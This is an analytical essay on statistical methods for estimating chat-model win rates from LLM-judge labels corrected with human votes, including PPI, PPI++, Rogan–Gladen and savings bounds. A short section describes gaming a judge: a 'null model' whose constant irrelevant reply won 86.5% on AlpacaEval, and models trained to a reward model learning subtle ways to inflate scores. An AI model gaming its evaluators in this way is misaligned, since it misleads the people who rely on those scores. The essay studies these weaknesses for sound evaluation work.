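AlpacaEval, a leaderboard from 2023, relied entirely on a language model as its judge. According to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), each model answered the same 805 instructions, and a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo compared every answer with one from a fixed baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. For each pair, the judge gave the probability that the new model's answer was better, and the model's win rate was the average of these probabilities.

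AlpacaEval shuffled the order of the answers but didn't correct for length, because the people in its data had a similar preference for long answers. This became a problem once developers started competing for places on its leaderboard. Asking the baseline model for as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own standard answers from 50% to 64.3%, and asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

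Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(judge prefers the model) = logistic(θ + φ × tanh(Δ/σ) + ψγ)

Here θ is the model's general strength relative to the baseline, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, σ is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the effect of length on the judge. In the last term, γ is the difficulty of each instruction and ψ is how much that difficulty matters for this model. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length has less effect. Setting Δ to zero and averaging the predicted probabilities gives an estimate of the win rate the judge would have given if both answers had been equally long.

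With this correction, the same prompt changes moved the baseline model's win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. An older version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose 20 places. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The corrected win rate could still be manipulated somewhat. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's between 23% and 29% by changing the model's target response length.

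The corrected figure also measures something different from a human win rate. It estimates the judge's preference if the answers were equally long, while people choose between the answers the models actually write and react partly to their length.

### Why a good ranking can hide a wrong win rate

A rank correlation of 0.98 mostly reflects how well a judge separates strong models from weak ones. If a judge ranked 38 models in their true order but swapped first with second, third with fourth and so on, it would pick the wrong winner in all 19 of these close contests, and its rank correlation with the true order would still be 0.996.

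Rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between models. A judge that halved each model's lead would have a perfect correlation of 1, even though it would turn a 60% win rate into 55%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made the opposite error in Han and Kim's experiment. It inflated the scores of models that people already preferred, which widens gaps without changing the order. Its correlation was therefore still 0.97, with only two of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order. But estimates based on its labels of how often people prefer a Google model to a rival would be about 15 points too high on average.

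Judges' rankings agree less with human rankings when weak models are excluded. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) restricted the comparison to models with similar Chatbot Arena ratings and found lower agreement in every setting.

### Answers designed to win

A developer can also write answers to exploit a known judge. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a "null model" that returned the same irrelevant text for every instruction. It had a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval, although a human reader would have rejected its answers.

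It is unclear whether current judges resist this attack. On LLMBar, a milder test that pairs a good answer with a worse but superficially appealing one, Soumik's five somewhat newer judges chose the better answer only 66.5% to 83.5% of the time with a basic prompt. Reading a few winning answers will expose a constant reply, but not a model that has learned subtler ways to raise its score. A model can learn these without anyone intending to cheat. If a company trains a chat model to score well with a reward model, as Cohere did for Command A, high scores from the same reward model are weak evidence that people will like the result.

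### When a judge is enough

Language model judges are fast and cheap. Han and Kim paid about $157 for more than 50,000 verdicts, while one human verdict on each of their 4,000 pairs would cost $3,400 at the *HAL* rate. Judges can also be more consistent than people. Where Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed with the human majority, 25 labels were enough to find the winner reliably, while eight of the 23 pairs of models needed 50 or more human votes.

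The best results come from a reward model that Arena trained on an unusually large dataset, millions of its visitors' votes, and uses to rank new chat models in under an hour. In a test on chat models that came out after the training data ended, the rank correlation with later human votes was above 0.98. The reward model identified the better of two chat models over 90% of the time when their ratings differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15. A 15-point gap is a win rate of only 52.2%, which would take thousands of human comparisons to detect. But the test prompts and voters came from the same site as the training votes, so a company with different users can't assume that the reward model would do as well for them. Arena also has to keep retraining it as tastes change.

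For most evaluators, a judge is enough to name a winner if its win rate is further from 50% than its largest likely bias. If recent checks against human votes on similar models and prompts found errors of up to 15 points, a judge win rate of 70% is good evidence that people prefer A, but 60% isn't. A company can use the same reasoning to discard the weakest of many candidate models before paying for human comparisons. This is even safer when the candidates are versions of one model whose responses have similar length and formatting, since much of the bias then affects them equally.

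Agreement between judges is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears, and only comparison with human votes showed which judges to trust. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each picked the wrong winner in only one of the 23 pairs, but it was the same pair for both, even though they come from different companies. A majority vote of all five judges had a rank correlation of 0.90, below the 0.97 of the best two. The more expensive Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 matched the human votes less closely than Haiku did.

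## How can judge labels be added without adding bias?

An evaluator can have a judge label every pair of answers, have people label a random sample of those pairs, and use the sample to correct the judge's average. The corrected estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor, but a better judge makes it more precise.

### The correction, step by step

Suppose a judge has labelled n pairs of answers, and people compare k of those pairs, drawn at random. The evaluator can then compute three averages:

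- H, the average human score on the k pairs
- J_k, the average judge label on the same k pairs
- J_n, the average judge label on all n pairs

The estimated win rate is

p̂ = H − α(J_k − J_n)

where α is a number that sets the size of the correction. With α = 0, this is just the average human score. The difference J_k − J_n shows how unusual the sample is. If the judge favours A on 60% of the sampled pairs but on only 55% of all pairs, the sample probably contains too many prompts that suit A, so H is probably too high and the formula lowers it. Statisticians call a cheap measurement used in this way a control variate, and Zhou and colleagues applied the method to win rates between chat models.

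The estimate is unbiased because a random sample has the same expected judge label as the whole collection. J_k − J_n therefore averages zero over repeated samples, and so does any fixed multiple of it. The judge's bias cancels because a judge that shifts every label ten points towards A raises J_k and J_n equally.

The variance depends on α. Let j be the judge label on a single pair. If n is so large that J_n has almost no noise, then

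Var(p̂) = [Var(z) − 2α Cov(z, j) + α² Var(j)] / k

The covariance, Cov(z, j), is positive if the judge tends to give higher labels to pairs that people also score higher. The expression in brackets is a quadratic in α, and setting its derivative to zero gives the best value:

α* = Cov(z, j) / Var(j)

This is the slope of the straight line that best predicts human scores from judge labels. Putting it back into the variance gives

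Var(p̂) = (1 − ρ²) Var(z) / k

where ρ is the correlation between human scores and judge labels. The saving ratio, ρ², is therefore the share of human comparisons that the judge can replace. With a correlation of 0.4, the saving ratio is 0.16, and an interval of ±5 points takes 323 human comparisons instead of 385.

When n is not so large, J_n is also noisy, and the factor becomes 1 − (1 − k/n)ρ². Half of the reduction is lost if people compare half of all the pairs, but only 10% is lost if there are ten times as many judge labels as human ones.

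### Ten pairs by hand

In this example, the judge labels ten pairs and people compare the first five.

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's choice | A | A | A | A | B | A | B | B | B | B |
| Person's choice | A | A | A | B | B | | | | | |

People chose A in three of five pairs, so H = 0.6. The judge chose A in four of those five pairs, so J_k = 0.8, but in only five of all ten, so J_n = 0.5. The pairs that the judge gave to A therefore make up a much larger share of the sample than of the full set.

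To find α, take each score's distance from its mean. For the human scores, the distances are 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, −0.6 and −0.6. For the judge labels, they are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and −0.8. Multiplying them pair by pair and adding up gives 0.60, and the squared judge distances add up to 0.80, so α = 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. The estimate is

0.6 − 0.75 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.375

Five human verdicts are far too few in practice. If the person had chosen A in pair 5, α would have been −0.25 instead of 0.75.

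### PPI and PPI++

With α = 1, the formula becomes J_n + (H − J_k), the judge's average plus the average gap between people and the judge on the sample. This is essentially prediction-powered inference (PPI), which *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proposed for scientific data in general. PPI's confidence intervals are valid without assumptions about the model that makes the predictions. *AutoEval Done Right* applied PPI to evaluating AI models, including with comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

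But PPI can be less precise than using human labels alone. Suppose that two models are evenly matched, that there are no ties, and that the judge agrees with people 70% of the time, whichever answer they prefer. The variance of a single human score is 0.25. PPI replaces it with the variance of the gap z − j, which is 0.30 because the judge is wrong 30% of the time. The best α, 0.4, lowers the variance to 0.21. PPI is less precise than human labels alone whenever the best α is below one half.

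Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this by estimating the best multiplier from the data. They call the multiplier λ and compare J_k with the judge's average on only the n − k pairs that people did not see. This makes the best λ equal to α* × (1 − k/n), and the resulting estimate is the same as before. The variance for any fixed λ is

Var(z − λj) / k + λ² Var(j) / (n − k)

Both methods have older equivalents in survey statistics, as Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *No Free Lunch*. PPI is the "difference estimator", and PPI++ is the "generalized regression estimator".

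### The cost of estimating α

The proof that the estimate is unbiased treats α as fixed. An evaluator who calculates α from the same k pairs gets a slightly different value for each sample, and errors in α can be correlated with errors in J_k. The product of these errors then no longer averages exactly zero, which biases the estimate. Zhou and colleagues accept this bias because it is usually negligible, which their experiments supported.

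Extra variance is a bigger concern when human labels are scarce. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic write that their intervals "always improve on classical intervals", but their proof is for large samples. Mani and colleagues worked out what happens in small ones. If the data follow a bell curve and judge labels are unlimited, PPI++ beats human labels alone only when the correlation exceeds

1 / √(k − 2)

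That threshold is 0.24 for 20 human labels, 0.14 for 50 and 0.07 for 200. These values are approximate for win rates, since verdicts of 0 and 1 don't follow a bell curve. Mani and colleagues also found that the usual intervals tend to be too narrow, because the calculation picks the α that gives the smallest estimated variance in the sample and then reports that variance.

Cross-fitting removes the bias. The evaluator splits the human labels into two halves, calculates α on each half, uses it to correct the other half, and averages the two results. Because each α comes from only half the labels, the threshold for 50 labels rises from 0.14 to 0.21.

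Another option is to shrink a noisy α towards zero, which Eyre and Madras (2024) do in *Regression for the Mean* by adding a positive constant to Var(j) in the formula for α. They found that ordinary PPI++ could do worse than human labels alone when labels were very few. One of their tests estimated how often a language model refuses a request, using random samples from over 50,000 human-labelled answers. An evaluator with earlier data on the same judge and similar models could also fix α in advance, which avoids the noise from estimating it. A poor choice would reduce precision but would not bias the estimate.

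### Working backwards from the judge's errors

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the judge's error rates instead. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. As before, s_A and s_B are the chances that the judge agrees with a person who picks A and with one who picks B. Rearranging the earlier formula for the judge's average gives an estimate of the true win rate:

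p̂ = (J_n + s_B − 1) / (s_A + s_B − 1)

The earlier judge turned a true win rate of 55% into 45.25%, and this correction recovers the true rate: (0.4525 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.55.

The evaluator estimates s_A from the pairs in which people chose A, and s_B from those in which they chose B. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this method for judges and give confidence intervals that account for the uncertainty in both rates. They tested it on Chatbot Arena votes for six models, using 10% of the votes to estimate the error rates of the judge, GPT-4.1-mini. Their 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time.

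The formula is unreliable when s_A + s_B is close to 1, because it divides by s_A + s_B − 1. If the sum is exactly 1, the judge picks A equally often whichever answer people prefer, so its labels contain no information about human preferences and the formula divides by zero. If the sum is 1.14, an error of one percentage point in the judge's average becomes an error of about seven points in the win rate. The division also magnifies errors in s_A and s_B. With few human labels, the estimated sum can fall below 1 by chance, and then the formula turns a higher judge average into a lower win rate.

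The next table compares the methods for two evenly matched models, assuming no ties, unlimited judge labels and a judge that is equally accurate whichever model the human prefers. Each entry is the method's variance divided by the variance from human labels alone, so a value above 1 means that adding the judge makes the estimate less precise.

| Judge agrees with people | PPI (α = 1) | Best α | Rogan–Gladen |
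|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.60 | 0.96 | 24 |
| 70% | 1.20 | 0.84 | 5.3 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.56 |

In this setting, Rogan–Gladen improves on human labels alone only if the judge agrees with people more than 85% of the time. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena votes, and none reached that threshold, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini exceeded it on AlpacaEval, where the task was easier.

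Rogan–Gladen is so imprecise because it uses people's verdicts only to measure the judge's errors. It ignores how often people chose A in the sample, which is direct evidence about the win rate. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show that estimating p, s_A and s_B together by maximum likelihood also uses this evidence, and in large samples is as precise as PPI++ with the best multiplier. They also prove that Rogan–Gladen has a higher large-sample variance than even plain PPI unless the judge is perfect.

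With few human labels, maximum likelihood can produce implausible estimates of the judge's two error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by restricting both rates to a range that is likely given the human labels. The restriction introduces some bias but reduces the variance. In tests that mostly used few human labels, it lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all items alike.

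### Turning labels into probabilities

A judge label helps predict which model people will prefer. If people choose A in 70% of the pairs that the judge labels 0.9, the best prediction of the human score for such a pair is 0.7. Chen and colleagues show that the most precise correction replaces every judge label with this expected human score. The evaluator averages the converted labels over all n pairs, then adds the average difference (human score minus converted label) over the k pairs that people compared.

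A single multiplier is enough for a judge that only outputs A or B, because there are just two values to convert and a straight line can pass through any two points. In the ten-pair example, people chose A in 75% of the pairs the judge labeled A and in none of those it labeled B. The judge labeled half of the ten pairs A, so the converted average is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.375, as before. The multiplier, α, is the difference between the two percentages, 0.75.

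A curve can do better than a straight line when labels take many values. Suppose that a judge gives labels of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 equally often, and that people choose A 85% of the time when the label is 0.8 and 45% of the time otherwise. The 0.8 label signals a clear win for A, but the differences among the other labels are uninformative. A straight line through these points reduces the variance by 7%, while the correct conversion reduces it by 12%. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with a three-valued judge label and a continuous human score. Linear and flexible corrections were equally precise when the true relationship was a straight line, and flexible ones gave narrower intervals as it became more curved. All of the corrections had roughly the right coverage.

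But the evaluator has to learn the curve from human labels, so a straight line may still be safer with only a few dozen labels. A compromise is an S-shaped curve with two parameters, which Eyre and Madras fitted with a penalty against extreme values.

Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, proposes a version for win rates. The judge scores each answer separately, and the difference between the two scores, d, becomes a win probability through either a logistic curve,

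1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

or isotonic regression, which can take any shape as long as a larger difference never means a lower probability. The average probability over all pairs is the estimated win rate. This method leaves out the final step of adding the average gap between people and the converted labels, so a badly shaped curve biases the estimate. The logistic curve has a particular problem: it always converts equal scores to 50%. If the judge gives A extra points for formatting that people don't care about, equal scores mean that people prefer B, and no value of β can correct for that. Adding the average gap would remove this bias.

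Sood's data also show that a judge may be unable to separate similar models. GPT-4.1-nano was the judge, and GPT-5 stood in for human raters. The judge scored both answers equally in 23 of 49 pairs of answers to the same prompt, and it agreed with GPT-5 on 22 of the other 26. But 18 of those 26 pairs involved a deliberately unhelpful system, and the judge agreed with GPT-5 on only four of the remaining eight.

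### A test on Arena votes

Chen and colleagues compared these methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena. They chose three pairs of models, each with Claude Opus 4 as model A, and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the same answers that visitors had voted on. The table gives s_A and s_B for each judge.

| Opponent | Votes | Claude's win rate | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 493 | 52.3% | 0.69, 0.74 | 0.67, 0.47 |
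| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 414 | 49.6% | 0.81, 0.50 | 0.82, 0.64 |
| Qwen3-235B | 494 | 45.1% | 0.70, 0.44 | 0.64, 0.50 |

The sums range from 1.14 to 1.46, where 1 is guessing and 2 is perfect. Each rate comes from only 41 to 49 votes and has a standard error of about ten points, so the table can't show which judge is better. It does show that both were far from perfect and often picked Claude when people had picked its opponent.

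In the main test, Chen and colleagues gave each method a random 10% of the human votes and withheld the rest. They repeated this with 1,000 random splits and counted how often each method's 90% interval contained the win rate computed from all the human votes.

| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Judge labels without correction | 0% to nearly 100% | not comparable |
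| PPI | slightly above 90% | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| PPI++ | about 90% | 0.27 to 0.30 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 0.76 to 0.96 |

Intervals from uncorrected labels never contained the true value in three of the six cases: GPT-4o-mini on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and both judges on Qwen3-235B. Uncorrected labels did very well in one case, GPT-5.2 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the judge's errors in the two directions happened to cancel. Rogan–Gladen's intervals always contained the true value, but only because they spanned most of the range from 0 to 1. Maximum likelihood and the conversion to expected human scores performed about as well as PPI++.

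PPI++ was clearly the best way to correct these judges, but the judges added little. With 41 to 49 human votes and no judge, the standard formula gives a 90% interval 0.23 to 0.26 wide, slightly narrower than PPI++ achieved. This is expected in theory when judges are weak and labels are few. A sum of 1.14 means a correlation of about 0.14, which is roughly what PPI++ needs to match human labels alone. The correction made the judges' labels safe to use, but whether they save any human work depends on the correlation.

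### Which pairs people have to judge

All the corrections based on α assume that the pairs people compare are a random sample of the pairs the judge labels. The evaluator can easily ensure this by using a computer to draw the pairs at random and getting a human verdict on every pair drawn. The assumption fails if annotators skip long answers, or if the human labels come from an older project with different prompts.

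Suppose half the prompts are about code, and people compare answers only on the other half. The judge is unbiased on that half but overstates A's win rate by ten points on code. The human labels then show no gap between people and the judge, so PPI makes no correction and puts A's overall win rate five points too high. More human labels of the same kind would narrow the interval around the wrong number. If the evaluator samples some prompts more often and records each prompt's probability of selection, importance weighting can correct for the uneven sampling. Most work on PPI for model evaluation also assumes that earlier votes don't influence which pairs people see next, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026).

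The main argument for using Rogan–Gladen is that the human-labelled pairs can have a different win rate from the full collection, as long as s_A and s_B are the same in both. Lee and colleagues simulated a true win rate of 50% and a judge with s_A = 0.9 and s_B = 0.7. If A wins only 25% of the human-labelled pairs, PPI estimates 40%, while Rogan–Gladen still gives 50% on average. Rogan–Gladen could therefore help an evaluator who has deliberately collected equal numbers of wins for each model.

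Changing the prompts or models often changes the judge's error rates. Fiedler measured this by having judges mark answers to biology questions as right or wrong, using MMLU-Pro, a test with known answers. For the judge Gemma 4 31B, the two accuracy rates added up to 1.18 on one model's answers and 1.53 on another's. If an evaluator estimates the rates on one model and reuses them for the other, Rogan–Gladen divides the resulting error by the same small number as before. In one of Fiedler's MMLU-Pro comparisons, this ranked the worse model first with high confidence. It is therefore safest to collect new human labels for the two models being compared.

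The judge must also be independent of those labels. If a company fine-tunes a reward model on the same k verdicts it uses for the correction, the model will match people better on those pairs than on the rest, and the correction will underestimate the judge's bias. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by fine-tuning on votes about other chat models.

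## How much human labelling does a judge save?

In most measurements on votes for chat models, using a judge saves between 3% and 26% of the human comparisons otherwise needed for a given precision. Better judges would save more, but people disagree with each other so often that they would still have to do much of the labelling even with a perfect judge.

### Savings on real votes

Zhou and colleagues measured the saving ratio, ρ², on two public collections of votes. One has 33,000 early Chatbot Arena votes on 20 models (190 pairs), and the other, MT-Bench, has about 3,360 votes on six models (15 pairs). Because a correlation calculated from few votes is mostly noise, they kept only the pairs with at least 100 votes, which left 121 on Arena and 14 on MT-Bench. They then calculated ρ² for each pair and averaged the results.

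The judges were GPT-4 and three reward models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned two of the reward models on human votes. To simulate a new chat model arriving, they held out one model at a time, fine-tuned the judge on votes comparing all the others, and tested it on pairs that included the held-out model.

| Judge | Saving on Chatbot Arena | Saving on MT-Bench |
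|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| GRM-2B | 10.6% | 5.7% |
| GRM-2B, fine-tuned | 17.1% | 10.9% |
| Skywork-8B | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Skywork-8B, fine-tuned | 24.8% | 12.6% |

An interval of ±5 points would require 385 human comparisons without a judge, 338 with GPT-4 as the judge, and 290 with the fine-tuned Skywork model. Fine-tuning tripled Skywork's saving on Arena but helped less on MT-Bench, perhaps because MT-Bench has only a tenth as many votes. The held-out test covers new models but not new users, so a company whose customers differ from Arena's visitors may save less.

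Zhou and colleagues checked whether ρ² predicts the real gain in precision. For each pair of models, they drew random subsets of the votes 1,000 times, estimated the win rate with and without the judge, and compared both estimates with the win rate from all the votes on that pair. They plotted the average error against the number of human votes, then shrank the human-only curve horizontally by the saving ratio. The shrunken curve matched the one for the judge-assisted estimates, as the theory predicts. But the check leaves out the sampling noise that the judge's average has in a real evaluation. Here that average was exact by construction, because it came from the same pool of votes as the "true" win rate.

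*AutoEval Done Right* reports gains of about 50% in effective sample size, the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a judge. If 100 labels with a judge give the same precision as 150 without one, the gain is 50% and the saving is 33%. The 50% gains came from tests on image classifiers and on models that predict the effects of protein mutations. On 16,000 Chatbot Arena votes about 20 models, the gain was 20% to 25% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 20% to 35% across all the judges tested, which means savings of 17% to 26%. These savings are larger than those from GPT-4 in Zhou and colleagues' test, but the two results aren't directly comparable, because the chat models were newer and the target was a set of Bradley–Terry scores for all 20 models instead of the win rate in one pair.

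A newer judge doesn't guarantee a larger saving. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, Xu and Sun (2026) had GPT-5.2 judge 39,716 Arena comparisons, excluding ties, and it agreed with people 68% of the time. They then estimated GPT-4-1106-Preview's win rate against all its opponents. On the 5,360 comparisons involving this model, agreement was higher, at 72%, but the correlation between the judge's choices and people's was only 0.18. That corresponds to a saving of about 3%, and PPI++ barely improved on using human votes alone.

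### Why high agreement can save so little

When two models are evenly matched and the judge is equally accurate whichever one people prefer, an agreement rate of a gives a correlation of 2a − 1. The saving ratio is therefore

ρ² = (2a − 1)²

A judge that agrees with humans on 68% of comparisons has a correlation of 0.36 with their labels and saves 13% of the human labelling. The saving is small because only agreement above the 50% expected from guessing counts, and because the saving is the square of the correlation.

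The formula overstates the saving when one model usually wins. GPT-4-1106-Preview won 76% of its comparisons, so a judge that always picked it would agree with people 76% of the time, more often than GPT-5.2 did. But that judge's labels would never vary, so they couldn't show whether a sample of prompts was unusually favourable to the model, and the saving would be zero. Xu and Sun's figures imply that GPT-5.2 was fairly close to such a judge, picking GPT-4-1106-Preview in about 85% of the comparisons that model won and about 68% of those it lost.

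Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that any agreement rate from 50% up to just below 100% is compatible with a saving of zero. They suggest averaging the judge's two accuracy rates instead, so that a constant judge scores 50%. In the notation used for the Rogan–Gladen correction, the saving ratio is at least

4p(1 − p)(s_A + s_B − 1)²

and the savings they measured were usually close to this minimum. For evenly matched models, the first part equals 1, so an evaluator only has to add the two rates, subtract 1 and square the result. Chen and colleagues' six tests on newer Arena models imply savings of very roughly 2% to 22%.

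A judge may also be useful on only some prompts. Suppose half of all prompts are about code, and the judge agrees with people 80% of the time on those and 50% of the time on the rest. Overall agreement is 65%, which saves 9% of the human labelling. If the evaluator sets the judge label to a neutral 0.5 on every prompt that isn't about code, the saving doubles to 18%, because the useless labels no longer add noise. The estimate remains unbiased as long as the evaluator applies the same rule to the pairs people compared and to the full collection.

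Xu and Sun call this approach filtered prediction-powered inference. For the Arena votes, they trained a classifier to predict from the text of the prompt and answers whether GPT-5.2 would agree with the human voter, and used its predictions to decide which judge labels to keep. With 100 to 500 human votes and 1,000 or 2,000 further judge labels, the filtered estimates had a clearly lower mean squared error than PPI++ in every setting. But training the classifier also requires human votes, and an evaluator who doesn't already have a large collection of them would have to count the cost of buying them.

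### The ceiling from human disagreement

A judge reads the prompt and the two answers, so the most it can predict is q, the average score that people would give A on that prompt. It can't predict which of two people with different tastes will happen to cast the vote. As before, let B be the variance of q between prompts and W the variance between people judging the same prompt. The saving ratio then can't exceed

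B / (B + W)

Suppose that people split 80 to 20 on every prompt, favouring model A on half the prompts and model B on the other half. Then the between-prompt variance B is 0.3² = 0.09, the within-prompt variance W is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and even a judge that always outputs the exact value of q saves only 36% of the human labels. Two randomly chosen people would agree 68% of the time, the same rate at which GPT-5.2 agreed with Arena voters. A judge with 68% agreement would therefore predict a person's verdict as well as another person could, but would save only 13%.

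The ceiling for chat is uncertain. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026), a study of question answering about meetings, describes a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. For evenly matched models, 80% agreement between people implies a ceiling of 60%. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their own choices 68% of the time, which would imply a ceiling of 36% or lower. A judge that also received the voter's age or country could exceed this ceiling, because part of W comes from lasting differences between groups of people.

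Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, had already described this limit before language-model judges existed. They wanted to reduce the cost of human ratings for computer-written summaries and answers to questions, using automatic metrics such as ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a text shares with a reference text. Let r be the correlation between the metric and people's average opinion, and let γ be W/B. They showed that the metric reduces the number of human ratings by a factor of

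(1 + γ) / (1 − r² + γ)

Even a perfect metric, with r = 1, can't reduce the human labelling needed by more than a factor of (1 + γ)/γ, which is the same ceiling in a different form.

They collected about 10,000 ratings and found values of γ between 0.36 and 1.23, which limited the possible savings to between 74% and 45%. The actual savings were only 7% to 13%. They then averaged two or three ratings of each text to estimate the savings if people's ratings had no noise. The same metrics would have saved 30% to 41%, so disagreement between raters had greatly reduced the savings. They also simulated a perfect metric, which reduced the number of ratings needed by a factor of 2.4 to 7.3. These figures are probably too high, because the "perfect" metric was an average that included the rating it was supposed to predict.

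The formula also shows that a better judge would save more labelling, as would a question that people answer more consistently. Chaganty and colleagues reduced γ from 1.00 to 0.36 by asking people to correct a summary instead of marking its overall quality, and measuring how much they changed. But each correction cost 40 cents, compared with 15 cents for a mark, and the amount of editing a text needs is not quite the same as its quality. An evaluator who wants to know which answer people prefer can't freely replace that question with an easier one.

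Collecting several verdicts on each pair also raises the saving ratio, because averaging reduces the noise from W, but it doesn't reduce the total number of verdicts needed. With K verdicts on each pair, N verdicts in total and unlimited judge labels, the variance is (KB(1 − r²) + W)/N, which is still lowest at K = 1.

A judge also does not remove the error that comes from using too few annotators. In the earlier example, 65 people made 800 comparisons, and differences in their tastes raised the variance by a factor of 1.57. A judge with a saving ratio of 13% would lower that factor to 1.44 and narrow the interval by 4%. If a different person had made each comparison, the same judge would narrow the interval by 7%.

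Since people's votes are noisy, better judges can't eliminate the need for them. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* proves that, under realistic conditions, a leaderboard that chooses model pairs as votes come in must keep sending some comparisons to people at random, however good the judge is. The paper's method cut costs by up to 53% in simulations, but it also favours cheaper model pairs, so this figure doesn't measure how many human labels a judge replaces.

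### The factor-of-two bound

Dorner and colleagues are best known for a stricter limit. If the judge is no better than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can reduce the number of human labels by more than half. This limit applies to any test with scores of 0 or 1. It assumes that a, the share of items on which the judge agrees with the true score, is at least 50% but no greater than p, the model's true average score.

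The first step of the proof shows that PPI++ with the best multiplier is as precise as any unbiased estimator can be, given a random sample of true scores and a judge that outputs 0 or 1. The largest possible saving is therefore ρ². Dorner and colleagues then use calculus to show that ρ² can't exceed one half, by finding the pair of accuracy rates that maximises it. They also give a second argument, which covers judges that output probabilities and is easier to follow.

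Convert each judge label into R, the actual probability of a score of 1 among items with that label. The variance that remains after using the judge is the average of R(1 − R). Now imagine drawing a random score for each item, which is 1 with probability R. It would differ from the true score with probability 2R(1 − R), so the remaining variance is half of this disagreement rate. If the judge makes at least as many errors as the model, the disagreement rate is at least 1 − p. The remaining variance is then at least (1 − p)/2, out of a total of p(1 − p), and the share that remains is at least

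1 / (2p)

Since p can't be more than 1, at least half of the variance always remains.

The assumption makes sense for a multiple-choice test, where the judge answers each question itself and the evaluator uses its answers as the answer key. If the new model is right 90% of the time and the judge 85% of the time, the judge is the weaker of the two. But a win rate measures a model's strength relative to an opponent, so two excellent models may each win 50% of their comparisons against each other. In that case, the assumption would hold only for a judge that does no better than guessing. A judge that agrees with people 68% of the time has a > p, so the theorem doesn't apply.

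A judge could therefore more than halve the number of human comparisons needed. For evenly matched models and symmetric errors, it would do so if it agreed with people more than 85% of the time, which is possible only if two people agree with each other more than 75% of the time. Today's judges usually fall well short of 85% on Arena votes, so a factor of two is still a reasonable guess at the largest reduction an evaluator can hope for.

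Dorner and colleagues' experiments mostly stayed within the bound, even where its assumption failed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the factor exceeded two with 0-or-1 judge labels only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 came close to a factor of two for some models, a saving of nearly 50%. Zhou and colleagues found an average saving of only 11.9% for GPT-4 on the same benchmark.

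Zhou and colleagues calculated the saving within each pair of models. Dorner and colleagues instead pooled each model's comparisons with all five opponents. They also dropped ties and used the majority vote where several experts had judged the same answers, which removes some of the noise in the human judgements.

Pooling comparisons across opponents can greatly exaggerate how much labelling a judge saves. Suppose a model faces a weak opponent in half its comparisons and wins 90% of them, and faces a strong opponent in the other half and wins 10%. A judge that always picks the stronger model has a pooled correlation of 0.8 with human verdicts, a saving of 64%. Within either pair of models, the judge saves nothing because its label never changes. The evaluator could get the same 64% without a judge by fixing the number of comparisons against each opponent in advance instead of leaving it to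 chance.

### How many pairs the judge has to label

The saving ratio assumes unlimited judge labels. With k human comparisons among n judged pairs, the earlier formula for the variance can be rewritten as

Var(z) × [(1 − ρ²)/k + ρ²/n]

The first term is the part of the human noise that the judge's verdicts don't explain. The second is the noise in the judge's average, and collecting more human verdicts on the same n pairs doesn't reduce it. If people compare all n pairs, the two terms add up to Var(z)/n, the same variance as without a judge. Chaganty and colleagues made the same point about automatic metrics, which don't help unless they cover many more texts than people rate.

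A fixed set of prompts therefore severely limits the saving. An evaluator with 800 prompts who wants the precision of 800 human comparisons can't save any of them, even with an excellent judge. If people compare 400 of the 800 pairs and the saving ratio is 13%, the result is as precise as 428 human comparisons, a gain of 7%. This limit matters for *Command A*, whose prompts are hand-written, and for the public subset of *GDPval*, which has 220 tasks.

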